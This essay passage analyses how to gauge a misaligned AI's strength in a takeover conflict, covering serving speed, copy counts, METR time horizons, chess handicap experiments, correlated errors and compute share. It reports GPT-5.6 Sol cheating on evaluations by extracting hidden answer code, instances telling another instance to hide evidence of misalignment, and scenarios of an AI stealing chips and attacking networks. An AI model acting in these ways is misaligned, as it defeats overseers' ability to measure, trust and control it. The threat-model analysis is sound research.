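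Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works this out for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so one reading takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Suppose each instance receives 8,000 tokens of input and writes a reply of 1,000. The reply takes 1,000 steps, and the rack spends about 869 milliseconds on the weights, including one reading to process the input. Stored context adds about 0.5 milliseconds per instance over the whole reply. Arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per instance, most of it for the input. The rack can do arithmetic for some requests while it reads memory for others, so the cycle lasts as long as the slower job. With B instances in the batch,

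time per cycle = the larger of (869 + 0.5B) and 1.5B milliseconds

Every instance gets 1,000 tokens per cycle, which gives the following speeds.

| Instances on the rack | Time per cycle | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 919 ms | about 1,090 | about 109,000 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | about 770 | about 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | about 330 | about 667,000 |

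Above 869 instances, the rack spends longer on arithmetic than on reading weights. Its total output stays at its maximum, and halving the number of instances doubles the speed of each. Below 869, the rack spends most of the cycle reading weights, which takes as long for a few instances as for many. Cutting the batch from 869 to 100 reduces total output by 84% and makes each instance only about 40% faster. A single instance using the whole rack would run at 1,150 tokens per second, one and a half times its speed in a batch of 869, but the rack would produce less than a five-hundredth of its full output.

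### Real chips and long transcripts

These figures describe ideal chips. Epoch compared its model with 111 test runs on Nvidia hardware and concluded that the chips reach about 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised memory speed, and that each step has a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds. In Epoch's full model, these corrections lower the rack's throughput from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

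The fixed delay reduces speed more than throughput, because it adds five seconds to a 1,000-token reply even if very few instances share the rack. With all three corrections in the simple formula, a batch of 100 takes about eight seconds per cycle instead of 0.9, and each instance runs at about 125 tokens per second instead of 1,090. Operators recover some of the lost speed with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one step. Epoch estimates that this triples output during the writing stage at a given batch size.

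Longer transcripts shrink the efficient batch. A rack reaches full output when it runs enough instances that arithmetic takes as long as reading from memory. A model relates each new token to every earlier one, so the arithmetic for processing an input grows roughly with the square of its length, while the stored context grows only in proportion. With 8,000-token inputs, each instance adds 1 millisecond more arithmetic than reading, and the rack reaches full output at 869 instances. With 25,000-token inputs, Epoch finds that it reaches full output at 130, which implies that each instance adds nearly 7 milliseconds more arithmetic than reading. Longer inputs also reduce total output. Epoch estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could write 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs, but only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs.

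Agents have especially long transcripts. *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports a test that replays real coding sessions, where the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Epoch treats all input as new, but an agent resends its growing transcript at each turn, and the chips read most of it from the cache. Epoch's calculation therefore overstates the arithmetic that agents need. The rack still has to store their transcripts, however. By Epoch's figures, a 128,000-token context takes up more than 4 gigabytes, so a GB200 rack can hold about 3,000 of them, however slowly the agents run. SemiAnalysis found that as the number of users grew, the older H200 chips, which have less memory, had to move contexts into slower storage, and the delays became unreasonable.

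### The price of going faster

An operator can't buy unlimited speed by spreading a model over more chips. With N chips, each one reads only 1/N of the weights, but the chips have to exchange partial results several times in every layer of the model, and the exchanges take longer when more chips take part. Ege Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple version of the trade:

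time per token = R/N + k(√N − 1)

Here R is the time one chip would need to read all the weights, and k depends on the number of layers and on the delay in passing a message between chips. As N grows, the reading time R/N falls and the time spent passing messages between chips rises. Adding chips beyond (2R/k)^(2/3) makes the model slower.

Using an outside estimate of GPT-4's design, Erdil's fuller model calculates that Nvidia H100 chips could run it at up to 106 tokens per second, with 460 chips serving a single request. The arrangement that gives customers the best value runs at 61 tokens per second, with 100 chips serving 213 requests. Making one instance 1.7 times as fast therefore takes about 1,000 times as many chips per instance.

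The top speed is also roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large has about half the top speed. Measurements of Google's PaLM models fit this rule well. The best times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights.

Erdil's numbers come from older chips and software, and better software has since increased the maximum speed. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a program called TileRT, which cuts the delays between steps, ran a model with 744 billion weights at up to 500 tokens per second on a single server, about three times as fast as a whole GB300 rack with the usual software. New chips have increased speed less. Erdil finds that each Nvidia generation from the V100 to the H100 raised the speed available at a fixed cost per token by only about 25%, while halving the number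 of chips needed.

Recent measurements show that throughput falls steeply as speed rises, even at speeds well below the maximum. SemiAnalysis tested a rack of GB300 chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model. Raising the speed from 78 to 170 tokens per second cut throughput per chip from 67,911 to 8,828 tokens per second, a factor of almost eight. These totals are too high to be output alone and probably include input that the chips reread from the cache, so the ratio is more useful. If each instance rereads input in proportion to what it writes, a chip serves about 17 times fewer instances at the higher speed.

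The loss was smaller for another model in SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B — GB200 NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72*, where going from 135 to 240 tokens per second cut throughput per chip by a factor of 3.4 on the GB300 and 2.8 on the GB200. At 187 tokens per second the older GB200 outperformed the GB300, so the exact figures depend heavily on how well engineers have tuned each system.

### Agents per megawatt

Electricity increasingly limits how much AI a company can run. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, therefore measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt in *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). The test replays recorded sessions of agents fixing problems in public code, and it increases the number of agents running at once until the system misses a target. At the slowest of three service levels, three quarters of replies must be generated at 20 tokens per second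 or more, and 95% must begin within 10 seconds. At the fastest, the targets are 180 tokens per second and 3 seconds.

Nvidia reports that its GB300 rack served 61,400 agents per megawatt at the slowest speed level, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, while its older H200 chips served 2,600. Nvidia lists this level as 30 tokens per second, but Artificial Analysis and another Nvidia post list it as 20. Epoch estimates that a person thinks at about 8 tokens per second, so an agent writing at 20 is still more than twice as fast.

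The figure of 61,400 is too high for a real data centre, because the power measurement covers only the chips and their memory, not cooling, networking or ordinary processors. The comparison with the H200 may also be unfair, since Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself and Artificial Analysis set up the H200. Artificial Analysis now publishes a curve of total throughput against speed per agent for each system, according to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. This describes a system better than a single number, because a megawatt supports many more slow agents than fast ones.

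Newer chips may need less power to run models at high speed. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin rack delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt at 160 tokens per second per user, but these are Nvidia's own measurements, which SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed.

### 1,000 fast copies or 50,000 slow ones

An AI system running 1,000 copies at 50 times human pace has the same throughput as one running 50,000 copies at human pace. Both systems do 50,000 hours of human-paced thinking in an hour.

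Fast copies also react sooner. Where a person would need a minute to work out what an alarm means and choose a response, a fast copy needs 1.2 seconds. However, the chips must also process new input before they start to reply, and even the fastest level in the Artificial Analysis test allows 3 seconds for that. Serving speed doesn't capture this delay. SemiAnalysis compared two systems that were close in tokens per second and found a wider gap in the time to the first token.

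The fast copies also finish long chains of dependent steps sooner. An attack on a company's network might take 500 steps, each needing an hour of thought at human pace and depending on what the previous one revealed. A human-paced copy working around the clock would need three weeks, even with the other 49,999 copies helping, while a fast copy would need ten hours.

Each of the 50,000 slow copies can watch one camera, server or conversation continuously, while each of the 1,000 fast copies has to cover 50. But if a fast copy gives each place the equivalent of a minute of a slow copy's attention, it gets around all 50 in a minute and misses only what begins and ends between visits. A fast force can therefore imitate a slow one fairly well by taking turns, but a slow force can't imitate a fast one on a chain of dependent steps. Taking turns uses memory, because the copy needs a transcript for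 each place. A copy with 50 transcripts also counts as 50 threads under one of the rules for counting instances, so under that rule the 1,000 fast copies count as a force of 50,000.

A few fast copies need more chips than many slow ones with the same total output. If they needed the same number, the fast force would usually be the better choice. Lanchester's machine-gunners packed the firepower of many riflemen into a few targets, but fast AI copies spread the same output over more hardware. In SemiAnalysis's DeepSeek measurements, producing a given output at 170 tokens per second takes almost eight times as many chips as at 78. A misaligned AI in hiding would have to rent or steal all of those chips and keep them from being discovered.

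The prices customers pay are some evidence of what speed is worth. Erdil assumes that a token's value rises as some power of the speed at which it arrives, and that companies offer the speed that gives customers the most value per dollar. The speeds on sale fit a power of about three, so a token that arrives twice as fast is worth about eight times as much. If customers cared only about the number of tokens, the power would be zero and companies would sell only the slowest and cheapest. But many of those customers were people waiting at a screen, so their spending is weak evidence of how much an AI would gain by thinking faster than its opponents.

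### Time spent waiting

Thinking faster does not make a lorry arrive sooner. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit that this sets. Let f be the fraction of a task that a person spends thinking, and let the rest be waiting that no amount of thought can shorten. If an AI thinks s times as fast, the whole task speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a task takes a person eight hours of thinking and two hours of waiting for a delivery, a machine or somebody's answer, then f, the share of the time spent thinking, is 0.8. An AI that thinks at 50 times human pace does the thinking in just under ten minutes and finishes the task in two hours and ten minutes, which is 4.6 times as fast as the person. At 10 times human pace it finishes 3.6 times as fast, and at 100 times, 4.8 times as fast. With infinitely fast thinking, it would finish five times as fast.

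Short waits matter too when the steps are short. In the Artificial Analysis test, an agent's median wait for a tool's result, such as a program's output, is about one second. SemiAnalysis's median reply of 413 tokens would take about 50 seconds to write at Epoch's human pace, and one second at 50 times that pace. With the one-second wait added to both, the step shrinks from 51 seconds to two, which halves the fiftyfold advantage. If the agent instead waits a minute for a person to answer a message, the step shrinks from 110 seconds to 61, and the advantage is less than twofold.

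A fast copy can work on other tasks while it waits. To stay busy, it would need 13 or 14 of the ten-hour tasks in progress at once, and 1,000 copies would need more than 13,000. This restores their throughput, but each task still takes over two hours, and the copies need 13,000 separate deliveries, machines or people to wait for. Without them, the 1,000 copies finish only as many tasks as about 4,600 people would.

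Human opponents wait as well, so the relevant speed in a conflict is how quickly each side completes a full round of deciding and acting. If a human team needs an hour to decide and an hour to move its equipment, and the AI needs about a minute to decide and the same hour to move, the AI acts about twice as often. In hacking, where carrying out a decision takes only a few seconds of computer time, the AI could act many times as often as the human team.

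### How fast the forecasts expect AI to be

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a future AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He says the computing power used to train it could run millions of instances, each absorbing information and generating actions at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how a national security adviser should respond if 50 million such geniuses appeared in about 2027, taking ten cognitive actions for every one of ours.

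The essay gives no derivation for these numbers, apart from a remark that millions of instances match the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027. It is also unclear whether the 50 million already accounts for speed. If it means 50 million copies at ten times human pace, they do as much thinking as 500 million people. If it means a million copies at 50 times human pace, they do as much thinking as 50 million. Amodei allows that the physical world, or the software the AI uses, may limit its speed, so his definition is consistent with Amdahl's law. Under that law, the difference between 10 and 100 times human speed may matter little for tasks with much waiting.

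The lower end of his range is ordinary today. Ten times Epoch's human pace is about 83 tokens per second, close to the 78 that SemiAnalysis measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro at high throughput. A hundred times is about 830, well above the 500 that TileRT reached. A million copies at that speed would need 830 million tokens per second. That is a small part of what Epoch thinks the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce with short inputs at the end of 2025, but more than they could produce with 128,000-token inputs. How extreme the claim is therefore depends partly on how much context each copy needs.

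AI 2027 calculates its forecast of a million copies at 50 times human speed. Its example uses 1,000 specialised chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory, to run a model with 10 trillion weights. At the slow extreme, each chip holds the whole model, runs 440 copies and reads 16 terabytes per step, which gives 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second. At the fast extreme, each group of ten chips shares one set of weights and runs ten copies, which gives 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Making the copies 30 times as fast therefore cuts their number by a factor of 440 and total throughput by a factor of about 15.

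The fast extreme assumes no communication delay between the ten chips, although Erdil finds that this delay is the main obstacle to speed. The forecast then adjusts these figures for more chips and for smaller models, which it predicts will need only 2 trillion weights by the end of 2027. Its table for the last quarter of that year lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, or about 32 times its assumed human pace of 10 words per second. That is less than 40% of the throughput of a million copies at 50 times human pace. The forecast splits its chips about evenly between number of copies and speed, and predicts a slight shift toward speed in 2028 because each extra copy will add less.

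Both forecasts measure human speed in words or actions, but an AI may need more words than a person to reach the same result. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do software work that takes a person an hour. A model that needed as many tokens and ran at 50 times human pace would produce about 1.5 million tokens in an hour, enough for 1.5 to 15 such tasks. It would therefore finish work 1.5 to 15 times as fast as a person, even if it never had to wait. A more capable model running at the same pace might need fewer tokens than a person for the same work, and it would then be more than 50 times as fast.

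## Capability, and what one more copy adds

An AI system's capability is the set of tasks it can reliably complete. The number of weaker copies needed to match one stronger copy depends on the task, and for some tasks no number is enough. We therefore can't reduce capability and number to a single headcount by counting each strong copy as a fixed number of weak ones.

### When numbers make up for ability

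Numbers help most when a correct answer is easy to recognise, as with a password or a program that has to pass a test. Suppose each weak copy solves a problem with probability p, independently of the others. Then N copies solve it between them with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each copy has an independent chance p of solving a problem, and p is 1%, then 69 copies have an even chance that at least one succeeds, and 300 copies have about a 95% chance. If p is one in a million, it takes about 690,000 copies to have an even chance. If no copy can have the idea that the problem needs, p is zero and adding copies doesn't help.

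When nobody can check the answer, the copies have to vote, and adding copies can make the result less accurate. With 101 independent copies answering a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each copy is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

The formula also assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences. That holds for guessing the password on a stolen file, but not for bribing a guard, because the first guard to refuse will warn everyone. If the AI gets only one attempt, its chance of success is that of a single copy, however many copies there are.

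### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to put capability on one scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This differs from how long the model itself runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR calculates the horizon by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day and recording how consistently it finishes each one.

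In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got three very different results depending on how it treated cheating. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, because it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

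For the same model on the same tasks, the highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of the readings robust, but it judged that Sol's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. Using the lowest reading, Transformer puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos.

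It is unclear which reading best suits a question about force. A misaligned AI wouldn't respect a test's rules, and a model that digs out hidden source code has shown some skill at breaking into systems, which matters in a conflict. But counting the theft as a success also credits the model with many hours of engineering that it didn't do.

Besides the problem of cheating, time-horizon estimates can be imprecise. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom.

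Even if we knew an AI's time horizon exactly, we could not convert it into a headcount. Two copies with a five-hour horizon are not equivalent to one copy with a ten-hour horizon. The two weaker copies may easily finish a ten-hour task that consists of ten separate one-hour jobs, but if the task depends on one difficult design decision, they may both get it wrong.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess gives a cleaner measure of how much material a weaker mind needs to beat a stronger one. The blogger titotal tested this in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* by playing Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs, with some of its pieces removed. titotal's rating is about 1,100 on the scale used for international tournaments, where a master has about 2,200 and the best human player, Magnus Carlsen, has 2,853. Stockfish's estimated rating is 3,549, which gives titotal about one chance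 in 1.3 million of winning a game in which both sides start with all their pieces. About 900,000 such players, each playing a separate game, would have an even chance of winning at least one. If they played one game together instead, they would have to pick the best of their suggested moves, which none of them can do reliably.

Chess players count a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one, so a full side without the king is worth 39. titotal's results were as follows.

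| Pieces missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's advantage in material | titotal's win rate | Rating that would give the same win rate in equal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rook | 14% | About 2% | About 2,750 |
| Two bishops | 18% | About 50% | About 3,549 |
| Queen | 30% | About 90% | About 3,900 |

titotal won nine of the ten queen games by avoiding large blunders and trading pieces whenever possible. Trading every bishop and knight would leave 27 points against 18 and raise the advantage from 30% to 50%. Without a rook, Stockfish won about 20 games in a row before titotal managed a draw, and it took some 30 more to get a win. The win rate for two bishops rests on only a handful of games.

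Two extra bishops are worth only one point more than an extra rook, but they raised the win rate against Stockfish from 2% to 50%. titotal explains that a rook starts the game locked in a corner, so Stockfish effectively plays the opening with equal material and has usually worn down the advantage before the extra rook can join in. A resource therefore adds little to a side's strength if the side can't use it in time.

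The weaker player also needs some skill to use an advantage. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level, perhaps 600 to one rated 1,800, and about 50 to an average eight-year-old.

titotal uses the experiment against an argument by Robert Miles, who compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster and concluded that the details of the fight hardly matter. An amateur with an extra queen can win, so a large enough resource advantage can defeat greater intelligence.

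### A program built to play from behind

The size of the advantage needed depends on the opponent, and Stockfish was a poor choice for this test. titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish when playing with fewer pieces, because a person can set traps that a particular opponent is likely to miss. Leela Chess Zero, an open chess-engine project, has built programs that play this way. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, these programs learned from models that imitate human players, and they win by exploiting human weaknesses.

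Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports a match between its chess program and 19 strong players for prize money. The program started 31 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. Its opponents in those games had an average rating of 2,166 and up to 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. The program played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to 12 games running at once. Every human who won scored at least 97% for accuracy, as judged by the chess engine Stockfish. The project estimates that, at this pace, a player needs a rating of about 2,400 to break even when the program starts without a rook, and about 2,600 when it starts without a knight. In blitz, it says, a player needs to be close to international master strength to break even when the program starts without its queen.

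titotal, at 1,100, beat Stockfish nine times out of ten with the same handicap. titotal's general point survives, since a big enough handicap still defeats Leela. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, beat it in about 40 minutes when it lacked both bishops and both knights, after several losses. But nobody could have read the necessary advantage off Stockfish's rating, because an engine trained to play from behind needs far less material to win.

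Thinking time matters as well. Playing without a rook, Leela had a performance rating of 2,909 in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, but 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. The extra time was worth about 600 rating points to the humans.

The online records probably overstate Leela's strength, because people who win consistently tend to stop playing or choose a harder handicap. The Jerusalem match is better evidence, although 12 of the 17 players with a rook's advantage were aged 12 to 23 and may have been stronger than their ratings.

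### What a board game leaves out

titotal lists several things that chess lacks and that favour the more intelligent side: secret information, a much wider choice of strategies, new technology, and the chance to persuade people to change sides. Cortés's native allies are an example of the last. A chess player cannot recruit the opponent's pieces.

The chess experiment also leaves out factors that favour humans. A misaligned AI that people discovered early might face the world's armed forces while it still relied on humans for electricity and servers, which could be a far greater disadvantage than a missing queen. titotal says the experiment reveals very little about what advantage would be equivalent to a queen in such a conflict, but thinks it would have to be much larger than having 30% more people.

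A more serious objection, from a reader of titotal's post, is that a capable AI would hide the fight from people until it was sure to win. Chess players know when the game begins, who the opponent is and which pieces each side has. In a real conflict, the weaker side might not know that it should be trading pieces, or might have given the AI control of some of them.

### The narrow range among soldiers

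Soldier counts can leave out ability partly because armies differ much less in ability than titotal and Stockfish do. *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators* (Orvis, Childress and Polich, 1992), a study for the RAND Corporation, examined American soldiers who operated Patriot missiles. In simulated air battles, soldiers who scored higher on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, an aptitude test that sorts recruits into a few broad categories, destroyed more hostile aircraft, let fewer defended sites be damaged and used fewer missiles.

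Moving up one category helped at least as much as a year of experience or frequent training. *Effect of Aptitude on the Performance of Army Communications Operators* (Winkler, Fernandez and Polich, 1992), a companion study of communications troops, also found that groups with higher average scores performed better.

These effects were large enough to concern the US Army, but an army with less able recruits could make up much of the difference by training them longer. Individuals can differ enormously in ability, as titotal and Carlsen do at chess, but an army's strength depends on averages over thousands of people, which vary less. The gap between an AI and its human opponents could be too large for a headcount to account for, and it could favour the AI in some kinds of task and the humans in others. In chess, no human has caught up with Stockfish through practice, and it is rated about 700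 points above Carlsen.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

One more copy of an AI adds less than one more equally able person would if the copy makes the same mistakes as the other copies. The effective number of copies is the number of independent minds that would be worth as much as a given number of partly redundant copies. Its formula comes from survey statistics, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives it for repeated answers from an AI model.

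Score each copy 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let s be the probability that a copy is right, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores of any two copies. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of one copy's score, which measures how much it varies by chance, is s(1 − s). Adding up the scores of N copies gives N of these variances, plus a covariance of ρs(1 − s) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. The share of copies that are right therefore has variance

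s(1 − s) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

For M independent copies the variance would be s(1 − s)/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of copies:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a million copies and ρ = 0.1, the bottom of the fraction is 1 + 999,999 × 0.1, or about 100,001, so the million copies are worth about 10 independent judges. As N grows, the result approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Copies | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.77 |
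|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.3 |

The 0.77 column uses the average correlation that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found between the errors of three models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 forecasting questions. By the formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper also cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is rough because those figures come from an earlier study. Part of the correlation is also bad luck, since an event that surprises everyone makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

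The formula also implies a limit for people. At the cited correlations, a million human forecasters are equivalent to between three and ten independent ones. The models' limit is lower by a factor of about two to eight, which is much smaller than the thousandfold difference between a thousand copies and a million.

Other tests of different models working together support the same conclusion. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge the same items, mostly on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine were equivalent to about two independent votes. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models voted on which software packages are relevant to cryptography, and their pooled answers were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations.

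Using models from different companies does not reliably prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The two models have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also tended to agree more when they were wrong, so an AI that becomes more capable may gain less from consulting others like itself.

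All of this applies when many copies pool their judgment on one question, but not when the work can be split into separate tasks. A million copies that each translate a different document produce a million translations, however correlated their errors are. In a conflict, the correlation would still matter for split work, because an opponent who found a trick that fools one copy could probably use it on all of them.

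### Work that is hard to divide

Some work falls between these extremes because people can divide it only up to a point. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, makes this argument about research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but two research teams that discover the same thing have gained almost nothing over one. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can work on different useful tasks at the same time and combine the results.

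Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". Let R be the amount of research effort available and P the amount that current methods can divide and recombine. Useful effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer:

useful effort = the smaller of R and P

His example is making a robot factory produce each robot faster. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise P by letting them test many changes at once.

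AI research has two bottlenecks of this kind. Some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, a limit similar to Amdahl's law. Researchers also have to plan work that doesn't duplicate each other's, learn from each other's results and combine them. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter constraint in the past, but automated research could increase R so quickly that P becomes the limit.

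He applies this to the forecast that AI systems will improve themselves ever faster once they can do AI research. Models of that process usually assume that doubling the number of effective researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell's result depends on how quickly P grows:

- If P grows at least as fast as useful research effort would, the usual forecast of an explosion stands.
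- If P grows faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than the supply of research effort, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell doesn't claim to know which case holds, and he says researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents mostly duplicate work.

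The argument limits how well a count of copies measures strength. If an AI can divide a project among at most 1,000 copies, another 99,000 add nothing to that project. They could still do other things, and a takeover attempt might consist of many separate projects, such as watching different people or breaking into unrelated networks. P would be much larger for such an attempt than for a single piece of research, and smallest for deciding strategy, where each step depends on the ones before.

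### Experiments on agent teams

Small experiments already show how much the value of extra agents depends on whether a task can be divided. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with the same total budget as the single agent. In the first, the agents worked separately and pooled their answers. In the second, they reported to a lead agent, and in the third, they debated as equals. In the fourth, they reported to a lead agent and also talked directly to each other. In all, the paper covered 260 combinations of model, team and task.

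Compared with a single agent, teams did best on financial analysis, where a group with an agent in charge scored 63%, against 35% for one agent, a relative improvement of 81%. One member could study regulation and news while others read company filings or looked at operations. Teams did worst at planning in the video game Minecraft, where a single agent scored 57% and agents working separately scored 17%, a relative fall of 70%. A single agent takes three steps to craft a wall. It looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the wall. A team with an agent in charge assigned the recipe to one member and the inventory, which everyone could already see, to another, and used its budget on messages.

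Averaged over all tasks, teams scored 0.3% worse than single agents, and the number of agents had no significant effect of its own. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold held in 94% of checks on two of the task sets, but the statistical term behind it was not significant under stricter tests. Messages between agents are one reason that adding agents helps so little. A team's reasoning turns grew roughly with the number of agents to the power 1.7, so doubling the team more than tripled the turns.

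*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar result for agents building web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. However, token counts measure compute use, and a side with plenty of chips might accept using more compute to finish sooner.

The fixed budget in Kim and colleagues' experiment matters even more for questions about force, because a misaligned AI that seized more chips could give each new agent a full budget. The experiment tested whether splitting the same computing power among several agents helps. The teams also had at most nine agents and worked on short tasks. The agents of July 2026 worked on a much larger problem, and their numbers seem to have helped despite the duplicated effort.

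### What copies have over people

Copies also have advantages that no army has had. New instances of a model can start with the same knowledge and notes, and can share code and records without years of education or a settling-in period. An AI can replace a lost copy by starting a new one from the old one's notes, whereas a commander who loses an experienced officer needs years to train another. Trammell expects the change from human to automated research to bring a large but finite one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together.

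Trammell also expects that AI models, unlike human researchers, will not leave a leading company to start competitors. Copies of a misaligned AI that shared the same goals would avoid the kind of dispute that made Cortés fight another Spanish force. There is a little evidence of copies helping each other. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR during the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. But copies may not share one goal in practice, since their instructions and experiences differ, and most of OpenAI's agents took no part in the July 2026 attack.

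Copies' similarity makes them poor independent judges but may make them better at coordinating. Two copies that would choose the same plan from the same facts can act together without exchanging messages, which also makes them harder to detect. The owner can also reduce the similarity. Trammell writes that today's instances are much less diverse than a human team of the same size, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He expects further training to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains. Greater diversity would lower ρ and make each extra copy worth more.

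### Capability on the three tests

Capability is hard to measure without making arbitrary choices. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon changed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how it treated cheating. The 50% success rate that defines the time horizon is also a convention, and a planner who gets one attempt would care more about the tasks that a model completes almost every time.

Doubling an AI's capability has no fixed effect on the outcome. Doubling its time horizon might bring a decisive task within reach, or change nothing if the task was already easy or is still too hard. The effect of adding copies depends on the work. Doubling the number of copies doubles the number of translated documents, adds almost nothing to a vote among a million copies, and can lower the score of a team planning in Minecraft.

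Capability is better than a count of instances for putting both sides on a common scale, because a time horizon is measured in hours of human work and so compares a model directly with a skilled person. But METR's tasks cover coding and compare a model with individuals, while a misaligned AI would face companies, armies and governments, many with AI systems of their own. Chess players and engines share a rating scale because they have played each other, or the same opponents, thousands of times, and no one has a comparable record of contests between AI systems and states.

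## Share of the world's compute

Compute share is one side's fraction of the world's AI computing power. The same chips can run more copies of an AI, run copies faster or train a better model, and a count of chips covers all three uses. The world total is also easier to estimate than most denominators, because a handful of companies design most AI chips and analysts can estimate their sales from revenue, company disclosures and media reports.

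Adding up different chips requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on low-precision numbers, which developers widely use to train and run models. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of these operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

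### Owned, rented and taken

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none and rent from cloud companies, so a count by ownership would put both near zero. It would put Google at about a quarter of the world total, although Google uses some of its compute to recommend content and rents some to customers, including Anthropic.

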